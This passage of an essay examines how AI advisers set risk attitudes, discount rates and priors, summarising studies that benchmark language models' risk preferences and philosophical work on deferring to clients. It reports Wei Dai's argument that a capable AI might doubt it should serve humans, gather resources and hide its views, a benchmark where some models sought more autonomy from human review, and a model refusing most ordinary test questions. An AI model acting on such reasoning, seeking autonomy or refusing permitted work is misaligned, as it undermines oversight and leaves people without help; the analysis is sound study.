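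The same difficulty affects project B. Suppose an adviser's method has an excellent record on questions that resolve within a year and gives B a 10% chance. If the adviser learned that the method fails over a century, they would fall back on 1%. If the record is equally likely whether or not the method works over a century, then by Bayes' rule it gives the adviser no new reason to think the method works over that period.

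An adviser who is 50% confident that the method carries over should give B a 5.5% chance, which makes it worth 275 units, and recommend it. One who is only 10% confident should give B a 1.9% chance, which makes it worth 95 units, and recommend A. Another thousand accurate one-year forecasts wouldn't settle their disagreement.

Longer-range forecasts could help. Suppose a good record on 20-year questions has a 90% chance if the method works over a century and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Such a record would raise the second adviser's confidence from 10% to 17%, which would make B worth 125 units and change the recommendation. But someone has to estimate the 90% and the 50%, and no AI system has been forecasting for 20 years.

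Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more broadly in *Winning isn't enough* that good performance is little guide to which beliefs are rational. They think people also need principles that don't rest on results, such as indifference or a preference for simple explanations. This seems right, but these principles give an adviser limited help, because their implications depend on how one divides the possibilities or measures simplicity.

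DiGiovanni argues against leaving all such questions to future AI systems, because the first systems people trust will pass their attitudes on to their successors. In his example, an AI commits itself to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" using its current rules for setting priors. If it later stops believing in priors altogether, the commitment still requires it to use them.

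### Trusting capable systems to work it out

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more optimistic. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the visible universe. Philosophical ability seems to have come with general intelligence, without evolution selecting for it, so it might come with superintelligence too.

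He also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that answers DiGiovanni directly. Developers would build many superintelligent systems with different rules for reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the best ones on questions without checkable answers.

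This is probably better than picking a system at random. If DiGiovanni's objection ruled out every inference from tested questions to untested ones, it would also count against a lot of ordinary reasoning. But several systems could do equally well on the tests and still disagree about project B. Adelstein accepts that the best rules for checkable questions might be wrong for uncheckable ones, and that a system might need the right starting intuitions. He suggests combining the best systems' answers, which would help if their errors differ but not if they all learned the same mistake from the same data.

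His other proposal is for human philosophers to grade AI systems, then for the best systems to grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Forethought, the research organisation that published his essay, reports that its interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. He and Moorhouse also discussed whether graders might reject conclusions that seem weird to humans and so lock in something mediocre. A grader who found a zero discount rate absurd could make this mistake without noticing.

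### When wisdom lags behind skill

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and the nature of philosophy, is less hopeful. He argues that current AI systems learn far less from each example than people do, and make up for it with huge amounts of data. They can therefore surpass people at games, mathematics and coding but lag in philosophy and long-term strategy, where examples and feedback are scarce. In 2026 Forethought interviewed him about whether this lag is inevitable. If the lag persists, an AI might help to build a dangerous technology before it could give sound advice on whether to do so.

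Dai has also argued that good philosophy conflicts with alignment.

1. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about them.
2. On some views that deserve to be taken seriously, serving human wishes can be wrong. Morality might be objective, for example, and humans might be mistaken about it.
3. A competent AI should therefore doubt that it ought always to serve humans. It might prefer to gather resources and keep its options open until it knows more.
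4. Training that punishes such doubts could teach the AI to reason badly about values, or to hide what it thinks.

He is unsure how much weight to put on this argument. One reply is that developers could separate the jobs, with one system doing philosophy, another planning on behalf of people, and others simply following instructions. One can also doubt that obedience is always right without having a better alternative, just as a doctor who is unsure about ethics can still respect a patient's wishes. But the fourth step does seem dangerous for an adviser. A system that has learned never to question its principal's 2% discount rate may also fail to mention that the principal has counted a hazard twice.

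### Extending human judgement

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy". He sees philosophy largely as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AI systems will often have to do. Rational beings might not all reach the same answer about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but people still care about extending their moral views in a way they would endorse.

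Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to reason like this, so the harder task is to get them to do it. For questions about the future, he regards grading short-range forecasts as a useful workaround, but in ethics, he writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind".

He thinks developers could begin before people solve these problems. Killing everyone or lying about one's motives is clearly wrong, even without subtle philosophy, so developers could first build systems that avoid such behaviour, then use them to work on the harder questions. A system that is unsure could often ask. His main exception is manipulation, because people will depend on AI advice while they are still working out what counts as manipulating them.

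This order of work suits long-range decisions, as long as nobody has to make an irreversible one in the meantime. It is also less demanding than Dai's worry might suggest, because a system doesn't need a complete theory of value to avoid deceiving its users. But human-like reasoning wouldn't select one discount rate, since Ramsey and Nordhaus disagreed about the rate. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value, so developers would still have to decide whose way of reflecting to copy.

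### Tools for people who have to decide

Some people would rather build AI tools that improve the judgement of individuals and institutions than build systems that make the decisions. They hope honest advisers would warn governments about dangers, including those from AI. A tool could also show the foundation which discount rates favour each project, and leave the choice of rate to the directors.

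Developers may train their systems not to raise concerns about AI development, and systems that aim to please may tell the directors that the rate they already use is sensible. Different groups may also choose advisers that share their tolerance for risk, so that the cautious hold back while others go ahead.

Dai also questions whether anyone can improve AI judgement in fields with little data without making the systems more capable in general. If the methods that help a tool reason about the next century also speed up the development of dangerous technology, people will have less time to use its advice.

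## What settings current AI models show

A language model that gives advice has some way of choosing between gambles, whether or not its developers intended it. Researchers can measure this the way experimental economists measure people's risk attitudes, by offering the model a long series of choices and finding where it switches from one option to the other. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

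### The move towards neutrality

In their simplest test, the model plays for tokens that have no use outside the game. It chooses between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15, and the researchers present each of the eleven choices 50 times. They then fit a curve to find the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model would take each option half the time. The gamble's expected value is 10, so a risk-neutral model rejects a sure 9 and is indifferent at 10. If it takes the sure 10, its certainty equivalent comes out at about 9.5, which the researchers count as neutral.

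OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards that figure. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The smaller versions moved less steadily. The smallest GPT-4 model switched at 8.97, while its GPT-5.4 counterpart was much more cautious, at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of neutral.

The answers have also become steadier. The researchers changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, the format of the reply and the wording of the odds, and measured how far the certainty equivalent moved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6, it never moved by more than 0.2 tokens. For Opus 5, it moved by 0.95 when the order changed and by 1.46 when the model saw all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is the most stable of the four, but the figures in their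 table are spreads, and Opus 5 has the largest, which makes it the least stable.

They think risk neutrality and steadiness across wordings have the same cause. A model that multiplies 20 by 0.5 gets 10 however the question is worded, while a model that relies on an impression may not. The early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they could see all the sure amounts at once or write out their reasoning before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

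Models that follow a firm rule about avoiding disaster seem to give answers about as steady as models that follow a firm rule about expected value. In some of the study's scenarios, a bad result triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Models that chose cautiously in these scenarios still did so when the wording changed, and their switching points moved by only 1% to 6% of the distance between the gamble's two outcomes. When the bad result was just a low number, such as less revenue, the switching points of cautious models moved by 15% to 24%.

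### Caution at higher stakes

Neutrality about tokens doesn't carry over to large sums of money. In another test, each gamble had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The prompt included the expected value, so the models didn't have to calculate it. The table shows roughly how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the expected value.

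| Model | Shortfall at $10 | Shortfall at $10 million | Sure sum as good as the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |

Two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral at every level.

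If they had no other money, Samuelson's three investors would accept different amounts in place of the largest gamble: Tom $9.3 million, Dick $8.7 million and Harriet $7.5 million. Sonnet 5 is about as cautious as Harriet at that level, and Opus 5 and Gemini are slightly more cautious than Dick. GPT-5.6 Sol chooses at both ends of the range like someone with logarithmic utility and about $6 million of other money, who has no reason to be careful with $10. The other models' caution about the $10 gamble is harder to justify. Dick would accept $9.50 in place of it only if he had about $15 of other money, and Rabin's theorem shows that diminishing utility can't sensibly explain caution about bets that small.

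Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two explanations for why models become more cautious as stakes rise, and don't choose between them. People do the same, and the models may have learned the pattern from their training data. Or alignment training, which makes models behave well, may also make them careful about decisions with serious consequences. Shumiao Ouyang, Hayong Yun and Xingjian Zheng have linked this training to greater caution. Either way, a fund manager who tests a model with $1,000 will learn little about how it would invest millions.

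### Choosing for someone else

The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a person or another AI, the model had to estimate that recipient's preferences. The table gives certainty equivalents for six of the nine models. GLM-5.2 is from Zhipu AI and Kimi K3 is from Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
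| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a person. In a further round, the researchers told the models that a person would get $10 for each token, while an AI would get extra computer processors or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. This usually made the models even more cautious, with 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts in that direction. None of this changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choices.

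If the same risk attitudes applied at lower odds, none in the table would be cautious enough to reject project B. The most cautious figure is Kimi's 7.76 tokens for a person. Anyone with that certainty equivalent would value project B at about 215 units, whether the caution comes from a power utility function or from one of Buchak's risk functions, and so would prefer it to project A's 100. They would choose A only if their certainty equivalent were below about 6.2 tokens. But Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and a model might treat a 10% chance quite differently.

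### The two Claude exceptions

The researchers then replaced the bare numbers with thirteen realistic scenarios. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. In one scenario, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a fund with a certain return and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly cautious in this scenario. In one reply, Opus 5 chose a certain 6% over the gamble, even though it had calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return. Its reason was that a pension fund owes fixed payments, so a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. That is a good reason for a pension fund to have a curved utility function.

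Another scenario offers an AI system a choice between two sets of rules for its own conduct. One lets it make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review. The other gives an even chance of 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus 5 chose a certain 14 over the gamble, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared a certain 34 with the average of 45 and took the gamble. Their replies treated autonomy as something to maximise, although the scenario doesn't state that more is better.

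It seems misleading to call Opus 5's choice risk-averse, because a risk-neutral agent that wanted less autonomy would also prefer 14 to an average of 45. This is the identification problem again, since we can't tell from one choice whether an agent dislikes the risk or the extra autonomy it might get.

Opus 5.5, the newer model, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every choice about its own tokens and 69% of the choices for a person. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused in nearly 36,000 calls. A refusal doesn't select the sure amount, and risk aversion shouldn't depend on which option comes first, so these refusals don't support the paper's description, at one point, of Opus 5.5 as extremely risk-averse. Mikaelson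 and colleagues suspect that the wording set off a safety filter, but they couldn't check because the refusals came without a reason.

### Twelve cautious models

The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. Each question gave the expected returns of two investment portfolios and their standard deviations, which measure how widely the returns vary. The model had to choose one immediately by answering with a single letter, A or B. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster could read the internal scores that set the probability of each letter, which showed how strongly each model favored one portfolio. For the five closed models, they estimated the probabilities mainly by repeating the questions.

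They assumed that a portfolio with an expected return of μ% and a standard deviation of σ% has a utility of

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where β measures risk aversion and is zero for a risk-neutral agent. A portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, for example, has a utility of 10 − 1,000β. The table uses this formula to work out the sure return that some of the models would find equally good. These figures are extrapolations, since every portfolio in the test carried some risk.

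| Model | β | Sure return as good as an expected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 7.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | about 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | about 3% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | −1.3% |

If the formula holds, Ministral would rather lose 1% for certain than own the portfolio.

The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both, and their rankings were rarely cyclic. Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices formed cycles most often, in about 14% of the relevant sets of three portfolios, which would leave it open to a money pump.

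The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both A and B. The odds of choosing A over B shouldn't change, because nobody has a reason to want the new option. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds stay the same. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.12, about what a fifteen-fold change in the odds would give. The models usually kept the same favourite, but the added option changed how strongly they favoured it.

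Position also affected the open models' choices. When the two portfolios had equal utility, these models picked the same position in 42% of cases even after the portfolios swapped places. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from their estimates by asking each question in both orders, but they couldn't remove the effect of wording. With the original wording, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091, which makes the example portfolio as good as a sure 0.9%. When they put the same information in a more compact form, the model's β fell to 0.00015, which makes the portfolio as good as a sure 9.9%. That is nearly risk-neutral, so the finding that every model is risk-averse depends on the wording for this model.

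### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Buchanan and Foster left out models that reason at length before answering and included GPT-4o and other older systems. The older GPT models were cautious in the token game as well. Answering with a single letter also leaves a model no room to work anything out. Buchanan and Foster describe their results as the preference a model has before it reasons, which matters when a model answers directly, without a full set of instructions.

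Reasoning doesn't explain all of it, however. Qwen3-8B, which appears in both studies, was neutral about tokens and dollars but cautious about portfolios. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain themselves before answering, Llama 3.1 and Ministral became less cautious, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 became more so. The caution also can't come from failing to calculate, since the question printed both expected returns and a neutral model only had to pick the larger.

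The subject probably matters more. Investment advice often warns against risk, and models were trained on a great deal of it. In the Rethink Priorities scenarios, only the pension fund case made GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly cautious. If the subject does matter more, a model has no single level of risk aversion, and an adviser's caution about shares is weak evidence of how cautious it would be about project B.

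### Training in a chosen attitude

Buchanan and Foster also tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude of their choosing. They set two targets, a β of 0.0001, which is almost neutral, and a more cautious 0.0045.

1. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the difference in utility at the target β.
2. They converted this difference into the odds with which the model should choose A over B. A larger difference means more lopsided odds.
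3. They adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring its actual odds closer to the target odds.
4. They added penalties for answering with anything other than A or B, for favouring a position and for letting a worse third portfolio change the odds.

On portfolios held out from training, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from its estimate. The misses are too small to matter in practice. The cautious model's error changes the sure return that matches the example portfolio by less than 0.1 percentage points. Training took about an hour for the cautious model and two and a half hours for the neutral one.

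With the penalties in step 4, the score for ignoring a worse third option was 0.80 for the cautious model and 0.95 for the neutral one, up from 0.59 and 0.36 with an earlier method that trained mainly on the target odds. But the untrained model scored 0.92, so the cautious model was more influenced by irrelevant options than it had been before training. Its preferences also formed a cycle in five of 120 sets of three portfolios.

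So a principal can specify a risk attitude precisely and check whether a model has it, at least for a small model and one kind of question. The test portfolios resembled the training ones, and the model answered with a single letter, as in training. The experiment doesn't show how either version would choose between medical treatments or between rules for its own conduct.

### How patient models are

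*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper in a Federal Reserve staff series, estimated the patience of several small open models using a standard economic problem about job search. Each day, an unemployed worker gets a job offer. Accepting it means earning its wage every day from then on, while refusing means collecting an unemployment benefit that day and waiting for the next offer. Impatient workers settle for lower wages, so the lowest wage a model accepts gives an estimate of its daily discount factor.

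In a simplified version, the benefit is £50 a day, and each day's offer is £100 or £200 with equal chances. A worker with discount factor d who takes £100 gets a stream worth 100/(1 − d). A worker who holds out for £200 gets a stream worth W, where

W = 50 + d × [½ × 200/(1 − d) + ½ × W].

The two are equal when d is 0.5. A worker who accepts £100 therefore counts tomorrow's pay for less than half of today's.

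The models' average estimated discount factors mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8, far below what economists usually find for people. If a period is a day, as in the basic version of the problem, even 0.8 would shrink the weight on a benefit to under 1% within three weeks, making projects A and B practically worthless.

These figures are poor evidence of impatience. Cook and colleagues told the worker to maximise lifetime income and stated the daily chance of death. Apart from the chance of dying first, a pound next month counts as much as a pound today under those instructions, so a model that settles early is doing the task badly or pursuing some other goal. Their calculation also assumes that the worker is risk-neutral, but a cautious worker would accept a modest wage early too. When they changed the internal state of Microsoft's Phi 4 along a direction meant to represent risk tolerance,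 its estimated patience changed as well.

Estimates for the same model also varied a great deal when Cook and colleagues told the same story in other ways, for example as the sale of a financial asset that pays a regular dividend. Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was 0.46 higher in the job version than in the asset version, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer, and the versions of Phi 4 that reason at length behaved less consistently than the ordinary one. Cook and colleagues also cite work by Yuzhi Hao and Danyang Xie in which models spread their spending over time roughly as they should under standard economic theory, so the type of task probably matters too.

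None of this shows how a model would weigh people living a century from now. A better test would offer choices like the one between projects A and B and vary the growth rate, the hazard and the delay separately. If the model's discount rate rose with growth when the benefits were money but not when they were years of health, its choices would follow the logic of the Ramsey rule.

### What models assume when the evidence is thin

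All three studies give the model its probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues state even odds, Buchanan and Foster state a standard deviation, and Cook and colleagues describe the range of wages. Their results therefore can't show what chance of success a model would assign to project B if it were given none. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Jingru Jia and others, cited by Cook and colleagues, in which models, like people, gave small stated probabilities too much weight. A model that treated a 10% chance as 15% would value project B at 750 units instead of 500, but that would be a mistake about a known probability rather than a prior.

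Models bring one kind of prior to these tests, a belief about what people want. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 assumed that a person would be more cautious than the models were. In its written reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick treated the decision-maker's risk attitude as unknown and assumed a default, which was cautious at some stakes and risk-neutral at others. Researchers could check these assumptions by asking people to play the same games.

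For a prior about something like project B, they could describe the project, ask a model for a probability, and then report that one of the 80/20 pilots described earlier had gone well. The model's odds should rise by a factor of four. A model that started at 1% and one that started at 10% could both pass. The test would show whether a model learns correctly from evidence, but not which starting point is better.

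### Skill or habit

Newer models might choose neutrally because they have become better at a calculation with a correct answer, or because training has given them a habit of taking the larger expected value whatever the question is about.

Mikaelson and colleagues compared the written reasoning of an older and a newer model from each of seven families. They collected 13,538 replies in which a model chose against expected value, and two AI models from other developers classified the reasoning without being told which model had written it. Most of the older models calculated the expected value in at least 93% of these replies, usually correctly, but then chose against it because of details in the scenario. Newer models more often ignored those details. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

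This points towards habit, since the older models could already do the sum. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its choice, which weakens this evidence. But the Claude models support the same conclusion, because Opus 5 is highly capable and still isn't neutral, so neutrality doesn't follow automatically from capability. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 were also more cautious about bare numbers than the models they replaced.

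Expected utility theory also gives reason to doubt that skill alone would make an adviser risk-neutral, because under the theory the right amount of caution about large sums depends on the principal's preferences. A skilled adviser would therefore be nearly neutral about $10 but follow the principal's attitude about $10 million or a teacher's pension. GPT-5.6 Sol behaves somewhat like this with money, but in the token game it made identical choices for itself, for a person and for another AI.

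A better test would state the principal's risk attitude. Suppose a model must choose between a sure 6 tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens for someone with square-root utility. The gamble is worth only 5 sure tokens to that person, so a model that can apply the stated attitude would take the 6, while one that habitually maximises expected value would take the gamble, which has an expected value of 10.

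The same test works without any mention of utility. Suppose a clinic with four patients can choose between a sure 4 doses of a medicine and an even chance of 10 or none. The gamble yields more doses on average, but it treats only two patients on average, while the sure option treats all four.

Developers could also find out when the neutrality appears by running the token game on copies of a model saved at each stage of training. If the model became neutral only after training on problems with a single numerical answer, that would suggest it had learned to treat every choice as one of those problems.

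## Whose settings an AI acting for others should use

Suppose an AI manages savings of 100 for a client with logarithmic utility, like Dick in Samuelson's example. The AI can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 120 or losing 90. Because the AI is risk-neutral and the gamble raises expected wealth to 115, it accepts. But to this client, an even chance of ending up with 220 or 10 is worth only as much as a certain √(220 × 10), or about 47. The AI forecast the odds correctly and followed an instruction to make the money grow, yet by the client's own preferences, its choice was as bad as losing more than half the savings.

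A mismatched discount rate can do similar damage. If a foundation discounts at 1% a year, project B is worth about twice as much to it as project A, but an AI that discounts at 2% will fund A, and the foundation will get only about half the value it could have had.

If an AI acts alone and its gamble fails, the client will probably notice the mismatch, because the account shows a large loss from a bet they would never have made. A mismatch is harder to notice in advice. If the AI had only recommended the gamble, describing it as an expected gain of 15%, the client might have agreed and later remembered the loss as their own decision. Advisers also choose which options to mention, so a foundation whose AI draws up shortlists using a 2% discount rate may never hear of project B. A person who reviews each recommendation can catch some of this, but only if they know that the recommendation depends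 on a setting. The AI could tell them, for example by adding that B is the better choice at any discount rate below about 1.8%.

### Copying the user or limiting the tool

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user, as an executor represents an estate, so it should take the risks that the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to a result, and its developers fix its risk attitude or keep it within narrow limits. Users can still choose between tools, as American employees choose from a menu of funds in a workplace pension. This illustration of such a menu, from the broker Charles Schwab, covers more than four decades.

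| Portfolio | Share in stocks | What $10,000 became | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

Savers can see what each level of caution costs, but the menu has no portfolio made up entirely of stocks or entirely of bonds.

An assistant that writes emails in someone's name should probably act as a proxy, since other people will assume its choices are the user's. For many other jobs, whether it should be a proxy depends on why a person's risk attitude matters. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives the example of a patient who can lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18 years. A risk-neutral doctor prefers the gamble because its expected loss is 1.8 years. Suppose the patient would have chosen the certain loss, but the doctor chooses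 the gamble and the patient loses nothing.

If the patient was cautious only in order to live longer, it is hard to say what the doctor took away. If the patient also cared about not being exposed to the 10% chance, the doctor took away something of value even though the gamble paid off. Thoma concludes that the usual arguments for deferring to people's values extend to risk attitudes in the second case but are doubtful in the first. Similarly, a friend who shops for someone needn't copy their habit of always picking the left-hand of two identical lettuces.

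Thoma also points out that a cautious person may be happy for someone acting on their behalf to take more risks. An AI should therefore ask how much risk the user wants it to take, which may differ from how much the user takes in their own choices.

An AI that fully deferred to its user's attitude to risk would be dangerous to other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose user is very averse to being late. The car might drive 30 miles an hour over the limit because that gives the best chance of arriving on time. The paper lists several options between full deference and a single fixed attitude, including copying the user within limits and starting from a default that the user can partly adjust.

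They lean towards the tool, partly because developers share responsibility for what their agents do. OpenAI funded the work, and developers have an interest in keeping control, but the speeding car example is a good argument for limits whoever makes it. It is a weaker argument for fixing the setting inside those limits. A tool with one built-in discount rate would apply that rate to everyone, although experts disagree about the right one and recommend rates from 0% to 10%.

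### Caution as the default

Sometimes the AI doesn't know the user's attitude to risk. Buchak thinks that when we don't know people's attitudes, we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would, and that we should defer to their attitudes once we know them. In her example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to go without them.

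Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them gains. A client whose planner is too timid loses a chance at something they value. The table applies the rule to two gambles for clients with savings of 100. The first is the even chance of gaining 120 or losing 90, and the second reduces the possible loss to 40.

| Client | Value of the first gamble | Value of the second gamble |
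|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 115 | 140 |
| Tom (square-root utility) | 81 | 127 |
| Dick (logarithmic utility) | 47 | 115 |
| Harriet (most cautious) | 19 | 94 |

If the AI doesn't know which of the four clients it is serving, it should refuse the first gamble by default. Refusing leaves the risk-neutral client 15 worse off, while accepting leaves each of the others between 19 and 81 worse off. But if Harriet is the most cautious reasonable client, an AI following Buchak's rule would also refuse the second gamble, which leaves Harriet 6 better off and the others 15, 27 and 40 worse off. An AI that weighed the size of both errors would accept the second gamble unless it thought its client was very likely to be Harriet. Buchak could reply that a loss the AI imposes needs more justification than a gain it passes up, but her critics want her to explain that asymmetry.

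Buchak has since suggested that her rule holds because choosing for someone is like dividing goods fairly among that person's possible future selves, with special concern for the worst off. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* replies that this would justify caution even when we know the person prefers to gamble, whereas under Buchak's rule we should defer to that preference. Philosophers also disagree about choosing for people in desperate situations. Hecht thinks a risky choice for them can be permissible if it offers a chance of a minimally decent life, while Jonker thinks their vulnerability is a strong reason for caution.

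The default matters most for long-range decisions, because nobody can ask future people how much risk they would accept. Some philosophers infer that we should be cautious on their behalf, and that this makes preventing extinction less attractive, since humanity's survival also carries large risks. Mogensen (2022) rejects this inference in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, partly because he finds no principle for combining different people's interests that would support it. His objection seems right, since a rule for choosing on behalf of one stranger doesn't determine how to add up the interests of billions of people, many of whom will exist only if we make certain choices.

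### Finding out how much risk a person wants

The best-known switching test for people is a list by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the riskier one. Between 56% and 81% of participants, depending on the experiment's conditions, were more cautious than a risk-neutral person.

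Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on such a list, though an AI could easily put one to a new user. People are more cautious when they play for real money, and more so as the stakes rise, but raising imaginary stakes has made little difference to their choices. Which of two people appears more cautious also depends on the method used to measure caution. Results also depend on whether people are buying or selling, since they typically ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it.

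Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks is much simpler and works better. A German survey of about 22,000 people used this question, with answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and the answers predicted how participants behaved in experiments with real payoffs. One underlying trait explained only about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes across areas such as driving, health and money, so the same person can be bold in one area and careful in another.

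Records of what a user has done are better evidence of their preferences than answers to hypothetical choices, but they rarely show which alternatives the person considered. They also include the user's mistakes. An AI that learned how much to save from the records of a man who underestimates his chance of reaching old age would copy that error along with his preferences.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into five broad classes by their answer to the simple question. A travel assistant would get the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest class one hour before. It could then adjust to the user's behaviour, but only for travel decisions. After a bad result, it could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether to keep taking such risks.

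Broad classes are precise enough for airport decisions, but not for choosing between projects A and B. Holt and Laury found that people's coefficients of relative risk aversion centred on about 0.3 to 0.5. Someone at 0.3 values project B at about 186 units and prefers it to A's 100, while someone at 0.5 values it at 50 and prefers A. The two would probably give similar answers on a scale from 0 to 10, so the AI would do better to describe both projects and ask which one the person prefers.

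### How investment law divides the settings

Financial advisers have long taken risks for other people, and EU law already separates a client's risk tolerance from their ability to bear losses. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since 2018, a firm must find out both before it recommends an investment or manages a client's portfolio, and the investment must suit both. Firms must look for obvious inaccuracies in what clients tell them, and may not make a recommendation if they can't get the information. Using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility.

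Since 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given the customer's investment profile. The profile includes risk tolerance, financial situation, need for ready cash and time horizon. The rule doesn't list the ability to bear losses separately, but a broker can hardly assess a customer's finances without considering it.

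The client decides how much risk she is willing to take, but how much she can afford to lose is a fact for the adviser to check. Suppose a client has savings of 100, needs 40 for rent next month, and says she would happily take a gamble that could leave her with 10. The adviser shouldn't recommend the gamble, even if she sincerely wants to take it. The adviser also shouldn't recommend it to a rich client who could easily afford the loss but hates risk.

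Clients pay investment firms partly for forecasts, so firms don't ask them how likely a fund is to fall. An AI adviser could treat the foundation the same way. It would ask the board how impatient it is, check whether the board's 2% counts the risk of war twice, and supply its own estimate of project B's chance of success. The analogy is weakest for that estimate, since funds have long price records and project B has none. The AI should therefore give the estimate openly and tell the board that, with no discounting or risk aversion, B is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 2%.

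An adviser should also correct a setting that rests on a factual mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a bet much like the one Samuelson's colleague refused, which pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. A client who tells an AI to refuse a hundred of these bets may not realise that together they have an average gain of $12,500 and only about a 7% chance of losing money.

The AI should show the client these figures and ask again. If the client still refuses, the AI should accept that, because the refusal no longer depends on a false belief. Developers who believe that expected value is the only rational standard might treat all caution as a mistake and train their systems to argue clients out of it. Asking again after supplying the facts guards against this, as long as the AI doesn't keep asking until it gets the answer its developers prefer.

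### One model and millions of clients

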